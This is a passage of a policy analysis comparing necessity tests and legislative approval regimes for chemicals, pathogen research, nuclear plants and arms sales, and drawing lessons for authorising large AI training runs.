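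In October 2022 Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella advised the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General of EU Court of Justice proposes annulling partial authorisation*. The Court agreed on 20 April 2023. It found that the Commission had weighed the benefits against an inadequate risk assessment and had deficient information on alternatives, according to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023).

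The annulled parts covered very broad uses, including the surface treatment of metal for the architectural, automotive, metal manufacturing and general engineering sectors. An alternative that works for window frames may not work for engine parts, so an applicant who puts both in one category can say that no alternative is suitable for the whole category.

According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for officials to compare alternatives, and phrases such as "various items" are too vague. They must also justify the function and level of performance they need. If they claim that customers would reject a slightly worse coating, they need strong evidence, including evidence of their efforts to persuade those customers.

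The performance requirement addresses the problem in the invented AI case, where the laboratory could pass the test by asking for 81% coverage instead of 80%. Under the Commission's reading of the judgment, the laboratory would have to explain why 80% was not enough.

The ruling had much less effect in the factories. The Court kept the authorisation in force for a year because the use would otherwise have gone unregulated. The Commission did not make a new decision in that time, so from 20 April 2024 the companies fell under a transitional rule that allows anyone who applied in time to continue until a decision is made. They could keep using chromium trioxide, but the conditions and monitoring duties in the annulled authorisation no longer applied.

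By May 2025, more than two years after the judgment, the Commission still had not made a new decision. It had found 12 other pending applications with incomplete analyses of alternatives and asked those applicants for more information. It also said it had far more applications than it could handle. Parliament had won stricter evidence rules for later applicants, but the companies it had challenged were still using the chemical, with fewer obligations than before.

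### The 2024 criteria and the abandoned reform

In April 2024 the Commission issued guidance on essential uses (JD Supra, *REACHing For Resilience*). It adapts the two Montreal conditions for the most harmful chemicals. An alternative can be acceptable if it performs well enough for society's purposes, even if the existing chemical performs better. This would stop a manufacturer from defending a toxic coating only because it is slightly shinier. But the guidance is not binding unless a particular law adopts it.

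A reform of REACH was the obvious opportunity to adopt it. The Commission promised one in 2020, but its scrutiny board rejected the first version in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). She argued that businesses needed legal certainty. Chemical industry groups supported the decision. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* cites a campaign group's count of 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

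The reform would also have moved away from individual authorisations. According to a Dutch government document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Commission planned to use restrictions more, which limit or ban a substance for everyone who uses it. Restrictions can still include exceptions, but officials would not have to examine each company's claim of necessity separately.

### From chemicals to AI

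Annual review suited methyl bromide because growers needed a fresh supply each season. If the countries approved too much in one year, the excess would be a known number of tonnes, and they could approve less the next year. An official who wrongly authorises an AI training run may be unable to undo the mistake, because the laboratory can keep using the model without training it again and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Later reviews could still stop new training or limit what the laboratory does with its own copy.

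Tonnes are also a better measure of harm than anything available for AI, because each tonne of methyl bromide that escapes does roughly the same damage to the ozone layer. A legislature could cap the computing power used for dangerous training each year. The cap would be easier to check than a claim about danger, but it would be much less accurate, because two programmes that use the same amount of computing power could produce models with very different abilities.

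Farmers can also test a new fumigant on a small plot and compare the harvests. Small-scale trials of AI are less reliable, since they may miss abilities that appear only in larger models.

Other parts of the chemical rules would be easier to apply to AI. The condition on stocks corresponds to asking whether an existing model would do the job. Officials could also require a laboratory to pay for research on safer methods, as countries had to show that they were researching alternatives to methyl bromide. Legislators should be more careful about exempting whole categories. If the test covered companies but not the armed forces, laboratories would have a reason to describe their programmes as military, much as the United States classified nursery soil treatment as quarantine.

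The EU's transitional rule would be especially risky to copy for AI. If a factory continues plating metal during a two-year delay, more workers are exposed, but officials can still end the practice. A laboratory that continued training for that long would probably finish the model before officials decided. An AI statute should therefore require a laboratory to stop training if a court annuls its authorisation, and to wait for a new decision from officials.

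## How did necessity tests work for research on dangerous pathogens?

In 2017 the US government adopted a necessity test for experiments that make dangerous viruses more contagious or more deadly. Officials reviewed only four projects under it before the government suspended funding for such experiments in 2025. The test was fairly strict for the projects reviewed, but the agencies funding the research decided which projects to send for review.

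Pathogen research is a closer parallel to AI development than chemicals are, because the research itself may create the hazard. A virologist who alters a virus may produce a pathogen that has never existed in nature and cannot be sure beforehand how dangerous it will be, whereas a factory that uses chromium trioxide knows what it is handling. The pathogen can also spread by itself if it escapes. Researchers make dangerous versions of viruses for a defensive purpose, so that others can prepare for them, much as the laboratory in the invented case wanted to find software flaws before attackers did.

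### The 2014 pause

In 2012 two studies showed that scientists could modify H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because their airways resemble ours. Wild H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the arguments about this kind of research in *High Risk Research* (2026). It reports that some scientists value the ferret studies for identifying mutations that might let the virus evolve to spread among people. But a laboratory that made such a virus could also release it.

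Two accidents in 2014 made that danger seem less remote. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

That October the government paused funding for experiments it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

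During the pause, a federal advisory board on biosecurity studied the risks and concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of these experiments needed extra review. It also recommended that the government consider ways to oversee such experiments regardless of who funded them, but the rules that followed covered only federally funded work.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2017) issued guidance in January 2017. In December, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted its own framework, usually called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). This lifted the pause on HHS research after just over three years.

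### The criteria

P3CO applied to research that HHS might fund and that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This term meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or virulent, and was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death.

An HHS panel reviewed each project against eight criteria. The fourth was a necessity test, which required that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk. The third was a weighing test, which required the benefits to society to justify the risks. The panel also considered whether the research was scientifically sound and ethical, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, and whether the laboratory could work safely and respond to an accident. The sixth and seventh criteria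 covered responsible communication of results and continued oversight.

Under the weighing test, a project with a trivial benefit and a large risk could not pass, even if nothing safer would achieve the same result.

But the wording of the fourth criterion favours the applicant in two ways. First, an alternative must be *equally* efficacious. A method that gave most of the answer at a hundredth of the risk would not count, though the panel could still consider it when weighing risks against benefits. The European Commission's guidance on chemicals is stricter on applicants because it accepts an alternative that performs well enough for society's purposes.

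Second, the alternative has to address "the same question", and the researcher chooses the question. Suppose a team asks which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Making and testing such viruses may be the only reliable way to find out. But if the aim is to protect people from bird flu, the alternatives include watching for new strains on farms and developing better vaccines. An AI laboratory could pass the test the same way by asking what a model ten times larger could do, since training that model may be the only way to answer the question.

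### The four projects

NIH referred all four projects to the panel. The table follows the current account from HHS.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's finding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes; no equally good, less risky method | NIH released funds in 2019; support has ended |
| 2018 | How bird flu spreads between mammals | Acceptable with changes; no equally good, less risky method | NIH released funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
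| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest, until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not published; mainly work on enhanced pathogens | Work on enhanced pathogens not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it |

None of the four projects passed unchanged, and two lost all their work on enhanced pathogens. Applicants for methyl bromide usually did better. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the panel does not seem to have approved projects automatically.

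Accounts of the 2019 project differ. On an older page, HHS said the panel had found some of the work on enhanced pathogens acceptable. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had approved the proposal with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it only after a revision replaced the work on enhanced pathogens with other methods. If GAO is right, the researchers found a safer way to continue after the panel had accepted the riskier one. The panel may have missed an alternative, or the safer methods may have answered a narrower question, but HHS has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

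### How projects avoided review

The panel could review only projects that a funding agency sent to it. In practice, that agency was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds and conducts most of this research.

GAO's main criticism in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". On either reading, an experiment with a 30% chance of creating a pandemic virus would need no review. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but NIAID had told its staff, in its own written guidance, to refer doubtful cases. For a hazard this severe, a statute should set a much lower threshold, perhaps any chance that a competent expert would not dismiss.

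The definition also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, whatever their pandemic potential, as HHS's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework* explains. It excluded surveillance and vaccine production too. These exclusions left gaps, though they are partly sensible because health officials need to collect samples quickly and vaccine makers need virus strains that grow well.

The best-known example is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study the risk that SARS-like bat coronaviruses would emerge in people. NIH officials told GAO that the grant fell outside the framework for two reasons. Nobody had shown that the viruses infected humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to people. The first reason is circular, since the research was meant to find out how much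 of a threat these viruses posed.

The researchers' second annual report described chimeras, viruses built from the genetic material of different viruses. NIH saw the risk and added a grant condition requiring the researchers to stop work if the altered viruses grew faster than a set limit. A similar condition would suit AI training, where dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. But NIH imposed its condition through ordinary grant management, so no panel asked whether a safer method would have worked.

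A separate programme regulates laboratories that hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. A list is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but researchers can create things that are not on it. In April 2021 an institution voluntarily told CDC about a planned experiment that could have made the virus that causes COVID-19 more dangerous. CDC responded that November by adding combinations of that virus and the original SARS virus to the list. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted results from a virus that combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The new listing did not cover it because it contained nothing from the original SARS virus.

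CDC had decided not to list the COVID-19 virus itself. Listing would have required hospitals and testing laboratories to report each positive sample, and CDC could exempt them for at most 60 days, even when it judged an exemption necessary for the emergency response. The limit was meant to keep exemptions short, but in a pandemic that lasted years it gave officials a reason not to regulate the virus at all.

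P3CO did not apply to private research either. White House officials could not tell GAO how much work on enhanced pathogens private funders supported. This gap may be tolerable in virology if officials were right in 2017 that the government paid for most of the work. The same gap would defeat an AI statute, because private companies pay for nearly all the most advanced development, so the statute would have to regulate the activity itself, whoever funds it.

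### A secret panel

HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of the panel's members. The panel's chair told GAO that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, and that secrecy protected their privacy and the integrity of the review. Staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research. These are good reasons to withhold names but not qualifications, and GAO could not determine whether the panel had the expertise it needed.

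HHS also did not explain how the panel applied its criteria. It announced that the two 2018 projects had no equally good, less risky alternative, but did not say which alternatives the panel had considered. This finding most needed an explanation, because rival scientists could then have checked it and perhaps suggested a method the panel had missed.

The panel's advice was not binding, so NIAID could have funded a project against it. GAO found no sign that NIAID had done so. The conditions NIAID attached to the two funded projects, including extra reporting, matched the panel's recommendations.

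GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the panel and its methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and according to GAO, it had not taken either step by December 2025.

In its second report, GAO found that NIH had supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on research that someone could misuse. Most of these would not have met P3CO's narrower definition, but with only four referrals in seven years, little of the riskier research reached the panel. HHS agencies told the president's homeland security adviser about the risks they had identified under that policy, but not the public. FDA officials said they did not publish such information because no one required them to. An AI statute should therefore require officials to publish their reasons, apart from details that would help an attacker.

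### From a new policy to a suspension

The government's biosecurity advisers also reviewed P3CO. According to PharmaNewsIntel, their proposals included amending it so that federal officials would review any research reasonably anticipated to spread or transmit pathogens.

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a single policy for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens and other research that could be misused. It places the pandemic research in "Category 2". A guide from Texas Tech University gives examples of lower-risk work, such as studies of how a virus binds to human cells, and experiments on human cells that avoid riskier kinds of serial passage. Serial passage means growing a virus repeatedly in new cells or animals, which can adapt it to them. Examples like these are probably more useful to a researcher than a general phrase like "reasonably anticipated".

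President Trump issued an executive order on the subject in May 2025, when the policy was a year old. The order directed the science office to strengthen oversight and enforcement for federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes pathogens more dangerous. It also called for guidance on suspending funding at least until a new policy was complete. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June.

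The suspension was still in force when HHS replied to GAO for the report published in January 2026. HHS said the suspension covered all dangerous gain-of-function research and would continue until the government revised or replaced the 2024 policy. During that period, even a strong case that a project was necessary made no difference to whether it could go ahead.

The government has twice stopped funding this research while it wrote better rules. Sanders and Casar propose the same sequence for AI. The first pathogen pause suggests that writing the rules can take years and that they may still leave a basic term undefined.

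### The Risky Research Review Act

Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, want to take the decision away from the funding agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent board of nine members. The president would appoint an executive director, with the Senate's consent, along with five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert from outside government. Federal agencies could fund high-risk research on pathogens only if a majority of the board approved it, and the board's decision would be binding.

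The bill closes some of the gaps in P3CO. It covers any experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a listed pathogen, a much lower threshold than "reasonably anticipated". The list includes the whole group of viruses that SARS and its bat relatives belong to, so the EcoHealth experiments would probably have needed the board's approval. Applicants would have to declare, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. If a project unexpectedly became high-risk, the researchers would have to pause within 24 hours and notify the agency within five days.

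Although the bill creates a stronger decision-maker than P3CO did, it weakens the necessity test. The board must consider 11 factors, the last of which is whether "procedures posing lower risks" could produce the same benefits, but no single factor is decisive. The board could therefore approve an experiment even after finding a safer way to get the same benefits. Under P3CO, the panel was supposed to reject a project if a safer method was equally effective.

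The board would have 120 days to decide. If it missed the deadline, the agency still could not fund the project. But if the research related to a public health emergency or a specific national security concern, and the board did not answer within 15 days, the agency could fund the work temporarily. A similar exception in an AI statute would be dangerous, because a laboratory could claim a national security concern by citing a foreign rival, and might finish much of its training before the board decided.

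Congress has placed conditions on some weapons tests, but it would not vote on individual experiments under this bill. Two committees would have access to all the board's records and receive a briefing at least quarterly. The board would have to notify them immediately if it refused a project, but could wait for the next briefing or annual report to tell them about an approval. That seems backwards, since approvals expose the public to the risk.

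The Senate homeland security committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act* reported that the committee had approved an earlier version by 8 to 1 in September 2024. The current bill went to the full Senate in September 2025, but by June 2026 Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* listed no further action. The House version was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends unless it passes them first.

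### Did the rules block useful research?

Supporters of this research can point to the long delay to the two bird flu projects. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 pause halted funding for their riskiest experiments. That funding did not resume until 2019, after the panel had decided that the work was acceptable and that no equally good, safer method existed. Most of the delay came from the pause rather than the necessity test. Some researchers may also have dropped useful experiments to avoid the review, since NIAID let applicants remove the work that would have triggered it.

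How much this matters depends on how useful the experiments are. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. According to one report GAO reviewed, scientists could not get some of this knowledge in any other way.

The evidence for practical benefits is weaker. Four of the eight experts said the research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One gave the example of quickly growing the COVID-19 virus in cells to test a vaccine. The other four disagreed. One argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. A 2023 article also said that earlier experiments on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any medical product approved by the FDA.

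The two sides disagree partly because they judge the experiments against different aims. The experiments have a good claim to be necessary for understanding how viruses change, but it is much harder to prove that they are necessary for producing a vaccine. Requiring a direct benefit may be too demanding, because basic research often takes decades to become useful. But it is reasonable to require a stronger justification than curiosity when an accident could start a pandemic.

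The risk is also disputed. Seven of the eight experts knew of no outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. The eighth believed the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Others thought a laboratory accident and natural spread from animals were both plausible explanations.

### Did the funders judge their own projects?

Critics say NIH should not make the final decision on research it wants to fund. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for giving that decision to a commission free of agency bias and private financial interests. *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*, published by the Office of Senator Rand Paul in July 2025, described the proposed board as the first independent oversight body for this research.

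The critics are right that NIAID had a conflict of interest, because it chose which of its own projects to refer and could ignore the panel's advice. AI developers have the same conflict when they assess their own models. But the four recorded cases do not show NIAID overriding the panel to fund something dangerous, and in 2019 it may have been more cautious than the panel. The projects that NIH never referred, such as the EcoHealth grant, are better evidence for the critics.

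An independent board would help with those projects only if it could find them. The bill would require agencies to notify the board at least 30 days before funding any life sciences research, whether or not they considered it risky, and the board could call in any project for review. However, it could appoint no more than 25 additional staff, and NIH alone funds thousands of projects a year, so it would have to rely heavily on applicants' declarations and the threat of prosecution for those who lied.

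## What can a legislature review, and what has its review changed?

Legislators had no vote on individual permissions under the chemical and pathogen rules, and the European Parliament had to go to court to challenge one. Legislatures have had more direct control in other fields. Finland's Parliament has voted on each large nuclear plant, and in 1993 it rejected one that the government had approved. For half a century the US Congress has been able to object to large arms sales, but it has never stopped one through the formal procedure.

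### Finland's votes on nuclear plants

Finland's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) is meant to keep nuclear energy "in line with the overall good of society" (translation by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment). Before a company can apply for a licence to build a large plant, it needs a decision-in-principle that the plant meets this test.

The company first applies to the government. The nuclear safety authority gives a preliminary opinion, and the local town council decides whether to accept the plant. If the council says no, the government must refuse the application. Otherwise, ministers consider how far the country needs the plant for its energy supply, whether the site is suitable, how the plant would affect the environment, and how the company would handle fuel and waste.

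A favourable decision then goes to Parliament, which can either reverse it or leave it in force unchanged, according to the guide *Before construction of nuclear facility*. Members cannot approve a smaller plant or add a condition.

The "overall good of society" is a weighing test. The need for electricity counts in a plant's favour, but the company does not have to show that no safer source could supply it.

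| Year | Project | For | Against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A fifth reactor for Finland | 90 | 107 | Parliament rejected it |
| 2002 | Olkiluoto 3 | 107 | 92 | Regular production began in April 2023, about 14 years late |
| 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 | 120 | 72 | The company let the permission lapse in 2015 |
| 2010 | Fennovoima's first reactor | 121 | 71 | Fennovoima later changed the design and needed a new vote |
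| 2014 | The same project, with a Russian reactor | 115 | 74 | Fennovoima cancelled the contract in 2022 |

The 1993 vote delayed the fifth reactor, but one of the companies behind the plan applied again in 2000 and won the vote in 2002. Both votes were close, and members of the same party voted on different sides. Members' independence from their parties probably mattered as much as the legal procedure, because a parliament whose majority always supports its ministers would only have confirmed their decision.

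The government also turned projects down itself. Electricity Forum's *Finland approves two new nuclear plants* reports that in 2010 the government refused the power company Fortum's plan for a third reactor at Loviisa. Parliament therefore never had to vote on that plan.

Parliament was better placed to decide whether Finland should have more nuclear power than to judge whether a given project would succeed. It approved three reactors, and Finland has built one of them. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, members voted for a Fennovoima plant that the Russian state company Rosatom would supply. They also asked the government to consider revising the whole Act, according to Industrial Info's *Finland green lights Hanhikivi nuclear project*. Members who wanted the plant but not Rosatom had to accept both or reject both. Fennovoima dropped Rosatom after Russia's full-scale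 invasion of Ukraine.

Members also had much less time than ministers. The company behind Olkiluoto 4 applied in April 2008, and the Finnish government took two years to issue its *Government decision-in-principle of 6 May 2010* (2010). Parliament voted eight weeks later. Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, issued a statement that appears to be about these votes. It complained that the government had pushed the approval through before the summer and limited members' access to specialist advice. The Greens oppose nuclear power and would probably have objected to any approval, but the dates give their complaint some support.

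### Why Finland is giving up the vote

On 12 March 2026 the Finnish government sent Parliament a new nuclear bill, according to Verkkouutiset's *Ydinräjähdekielto säilyy ennallaan uuden ydinenergialain esityksessä* (2026). Under the bill, ministers alone make the decision-in-principle, and a single ministry decides on plants with a heat output of up to 50 megawatts. Parliament receives a report on the government's decisions but no longer votes on them, as Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* reported when the draft came out.

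Parliament passed the bill on 17 June by 126 votes to 61, with 12 members absent, according to Eduskunta's minutes (*Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). The law should take effect on 1 January 2027.

The main argument for the change was speed. Heikki Vestman, an MP from the governing National Coalition Party, said in his party's press release, *Kokoomuksen Vestman* (Kokoomuksen eduskuntaryhmä, 2026), that the reform would make licensing faster and allow one decision to cover several small reactors. Parliament's economic affairs committee agreed in *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (Eduskunnan talousvaliokunta, 2026). It reasoned that Parliament would still control nuclear power by setting the conditions every plant must meet, and noted that the constitutional law committee had found the new procedure acceptable.

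Town councils keep their veto, since a company will need the local council's consent before it can apply for a construction licence for any kind of plant. From January, a town council will therefore be able to stop a nuclear plant, while the national Parliament will have to change the law to do so.

Estonia made the opposite choice in the same month. Its new nuclear act requires parliament's approval before anyone builds a plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law* (2026).

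The Finnish reform suggests that a legislature may soon lose its power of prior approval once a government wants many projects quickly. Five votes on reactors in 38 years took little of Parliament's time. Separate votes on a dozen identical small reactors would take more, and members would learn little from the last few. Similarly, a parliament could vote on two or three very large AI training runs a year, but not every time a company fine-tunes a model.

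The local veto would be much harder to transfer to AI. The people near a reactor bear most of the risk of an accident, so asking them first is reasonable. But a model that escapes from a data centre is no more dangerous to the nearest town than to a city on another continent.

### Approving a type of reactor in Britain

Britain's Parliament avoids repeated votes by approving types of reactor instead of individual plants. Under regulations from 2004, nobody may introduce a new kind of activity that exposes people to radiation until a minister makes a "justification decision" that its benefits outweigh the harm to health. For a type of reactor, the minister makes this decision in a statutory instrument (a regulation issued under powers from an Act of Parliament), and both Houses must approve it.

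In Britain, as in Finland, getting parliamentary approval for nuclear plants proved easier than building them. Parliament approved the French EPR and American AP1000 reactor designs in 2010 and a Japanese design in 2015. Companies are building EPRs in Somerset and Suffolk, but Toshiba gave up its plan for AP1000s in Cumbria in 2018, and Hitachi withdrew from its Welsh project in 2020.

One justification decision covers any number of reactors of the same type, though each plant still needs a site licence, planning permission and environmental permits. The minister can reopen the decision if important new evidence about the benefits or harms appears.

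Approving AI models by type would save a legislature time, but a type of model is much harder to define than a type of reactor. Two EPR reactors behave alike because engineers build them from the same drawings, whereas two models of the same size and design can have very different abilities if their developers train them on different data. A vote to approve "models of up to this size for finding software flaws" might cover one model that can only read code and another that can break into a power station's computers.

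### Arms sales and the missing veto

Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the US president has to notify Congress before the government offers a large arms sale to another country. The government then has to wait 30 days in most cases, or 15 days if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. The sale then goes ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

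Congress has never stopped a sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and 66 senators voted to override him, one fewer than needed. But Congress did change the sale, because Reagan had already taken the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles out of the package to win votes.

Members of Congress often have more influence over an arms sale before the formal notice than after it. By custom, the State Department first shows a planned sale to the leading Democrat and Republican on each of the two foreign affairs committees, and usually waits until all four agree before formally notifying Congress. Senator Bob Menendez used this custom to hold up a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. The department notified Congress of the sale only in January 2024, after he had lost his post as committee chair and Turkey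 had agreed to let Sweden join NATO.

However, a president can ignore a custom. In February 2025 the department went ahead with more than $7 billion of bombs and missiles for Israel without Representative Gregory Meeks's agreement.

The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires the sale. In May 2019 the Trump administration used this power for 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion, citing the threat from Iran. Both houses passed three resolutions against parts of the package. Trump vetoed all three in July, and the Senate fell well short of the 67 votes needed to override the vetoes.

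The State Department's inspector general later found that officials had followed the procedure for declaring an emergency. He did not examine whether an emergency existed, and the Act does not define the term. The declaration is in effect a claim of necessity that no one outside the executive has to check.

Presidents of both parties have used the exception since. The Biden administration used it for ammunition for Ukraine in 2022 and twice for Israel in December 2023. The second Trump administration used it in early 2025 for roughly $3 billion of bombs and bulldozers for Israel. Some of these emergencies were real, since Ukraine was under attack and short of ammunition. But the exception does not limit a president much, because it also covers a country that simply wants its next delivery sooner.

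The national security exception in the Risky Research Review Act has a similar weakness. If an AI statute included the same exception, a laboratory might finish training before Congress had passed a measure, the president had vetoed it, and Congress had failed to override the veto.

### Why Congress needs the president to say no

Congress once had a stronger way to object. From the 1930s, it wrote "legislative vetoes" into many laws, which let one or both houses cancel a decision by the executive without the president's signature. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

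Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya, overstayed his student visa in the United States. In 1974 an immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The following year the House of Representatives used a legislative veto to overturn that decision and similar ones for five other people. Chadha challenged the veto and won in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two.

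The Court held that the House had legislated by changing Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution allows Congress to legislate only if both houses pass the same measure and send it to the president to sign or veto. The House had acted alone and had not sent its measure to the president.

Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the legislative veto had let Congress give the executive wide powers while keeping some control over their use. Without the veto, he argued, Congress would have to either withhold those powers or give up that control. He also said the ruling invalidated parts of nearly 200 laws. He was right about the effect on arms sales. The Arms Export Control Act had let both houses block a sale without the president's signature, but in 1986 Congress had to replace that power with a resolution that the president can veto.

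If everyone votes, a president's veto of a resolution of disapproval needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 members of the House to stand. In the Congress that begins in January 2027, Democrats will have enough members to pass a resolution against an AI authorisation, if they can get it to a vote, but they will be 11 senators and about 31 representatives short of overriding a veto by President Trump.

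*Chadha* does not prevent Congress from requiring prior approval. A law can forbid a programme until Congress passes another law permitting it, because both houses and the president then take part in the usual way. The Constitution's Import-Export Clause works this way, as would Representative Jayapal's charters for large AI companies.

Under prior approval, a majority in either house can stop a programme by voting against it, and party leaders can stop it by never holding a vote. In the Senate, 41 members can block most bills with a filibuster. These obstacles suit a law meant to treat dangerous development as forbidden, but a few senators could also use them to block a necessary programme until they got something unrelated in return. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 60 days and barring a filibuster, as it has done for some trade agreements.

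A disapproval procedure works better when the presidency has just changed hands. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new federal regulation by joint resolution. Congress used this power once in the first 20 years. It used it 16 times in 2017 and 2018, mostly on regulations from the Obama administration, because President Trump was willing to sign the resolutions. Congress could cancel AI authorisations granted by an outgoing president in the same way, though a laboratory might already have trained the models.

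### Regulations in the British Parliament

British law has no equivalent of *Chadha*, so an Act can let either House cancel a minister's regulation. Many Acts do, but legislators hardly ever use this power.

The affirmative procedure, which ministers use for reactor designs, requires both Houses to approve an instrument. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. Parliament cannot amend an instrument under either procedure.

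The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, counted fewer than 20 rejections among roughly 170,000 instruments between 1950 and the mid-2010s. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Requiring an approval vote therefore has little more practical effect than using the negative procedure. The government almost always has a majority in the Commons and tells its members how to vote. It also controls most of the timetable, so it can usually avoid a debate on a negative instrument.

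Counting defeats misses some of Parliament's influence, since ministers can withdraw or rewrite an instrument that looks likely to cause trouble. The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, can also force a change without formally rejecting an instrument. In October 2015 the Lords voted to delay cuts to tax credits, which are payments to people on low incomes. The government abandoned the cuts a month later, but few instruments get that much attention.

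The British superintelligence draft uses the negative procedure by default. This is less risky because most of the instruments would restrict developers. If Parliament ignored a new rule on laboratory precautions, the rule would stay in force and the public would be safer. The negative procedure is dangerous when it applies to permissions, because hazardous work can then begin if Parliament does nothing.

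Ministers could use the negative procedure in the ControlAI draft to weaken the rules as well as tighten them. Suppose one home secretary requires laboratories to remove material on hacking from their training data, and the next wants a much looser filter. The second would have to give Parliament a fresh statement of the evidence but would not have to win a vote.

The draft requires approval before a minister removes a supplier of computing power from the register of companies that must report on their customers. Extending that rule to any other change that loosens control would make sense. Ministers could then tighten the precautions quickly but relax them only after both Houses agreed.

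A reasonable argument for doing the reverse is that adding a skill to the draft's list extends a crime that carries a life sentence, so Parliament should vote first, as the draft requires. Legislators could satisfy both concerns by requiring a vote for new crimes and looser safeguards, and using the negative procedure only for stricter safeguards that do not create crimes.

### Telling Congress about secret operations

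The weakest form of review is a duty to report. The best-known American example is the duty to report covert action, meaning operations to influence events in another country while hiding the US government's role.

Since 1974 the president has had to make a formal "finding" before the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carries out a covert action. The president must now determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must be in writing. In an emergency the president can act on a written record of the decision, but must sign the finding within 48 hours.

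The president then reports the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight members: the party leaders in each house and the leading Democrat and Republican on each intelligence committee. If the president tells nobody in advance, the president must inform the committees in a "timely fashion" and explain the delay.

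No one votes on the finding, and courts normally don't see it. The necessity test is also fairly loose, because the president chooses the foreign policy objective and does not have to show that diplomacy or sanctions would fail. Members who object can complain to the president privately or try to cut off funding.

Legislatures have sometimes cut off support for covert operations. In December 1975 the Senate voted to end covert support for two of the factions in Angola's civil war, and the House followed in January. President Ford disliked the restriction but signed it because it was part of a bill that funded the whole defence department. This suggests that a report to legislators has more effect when the executive will soon need something from them.

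A duty to report also fails if the executive ignores it. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a finding in which he approved secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. The committees learned about the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. An earlier shipment had gone ahead without a written finding, and officials drew one up afterwards to cover it. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring written findings and forbidding retroactive ones.

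### Notice before testing nerve agents

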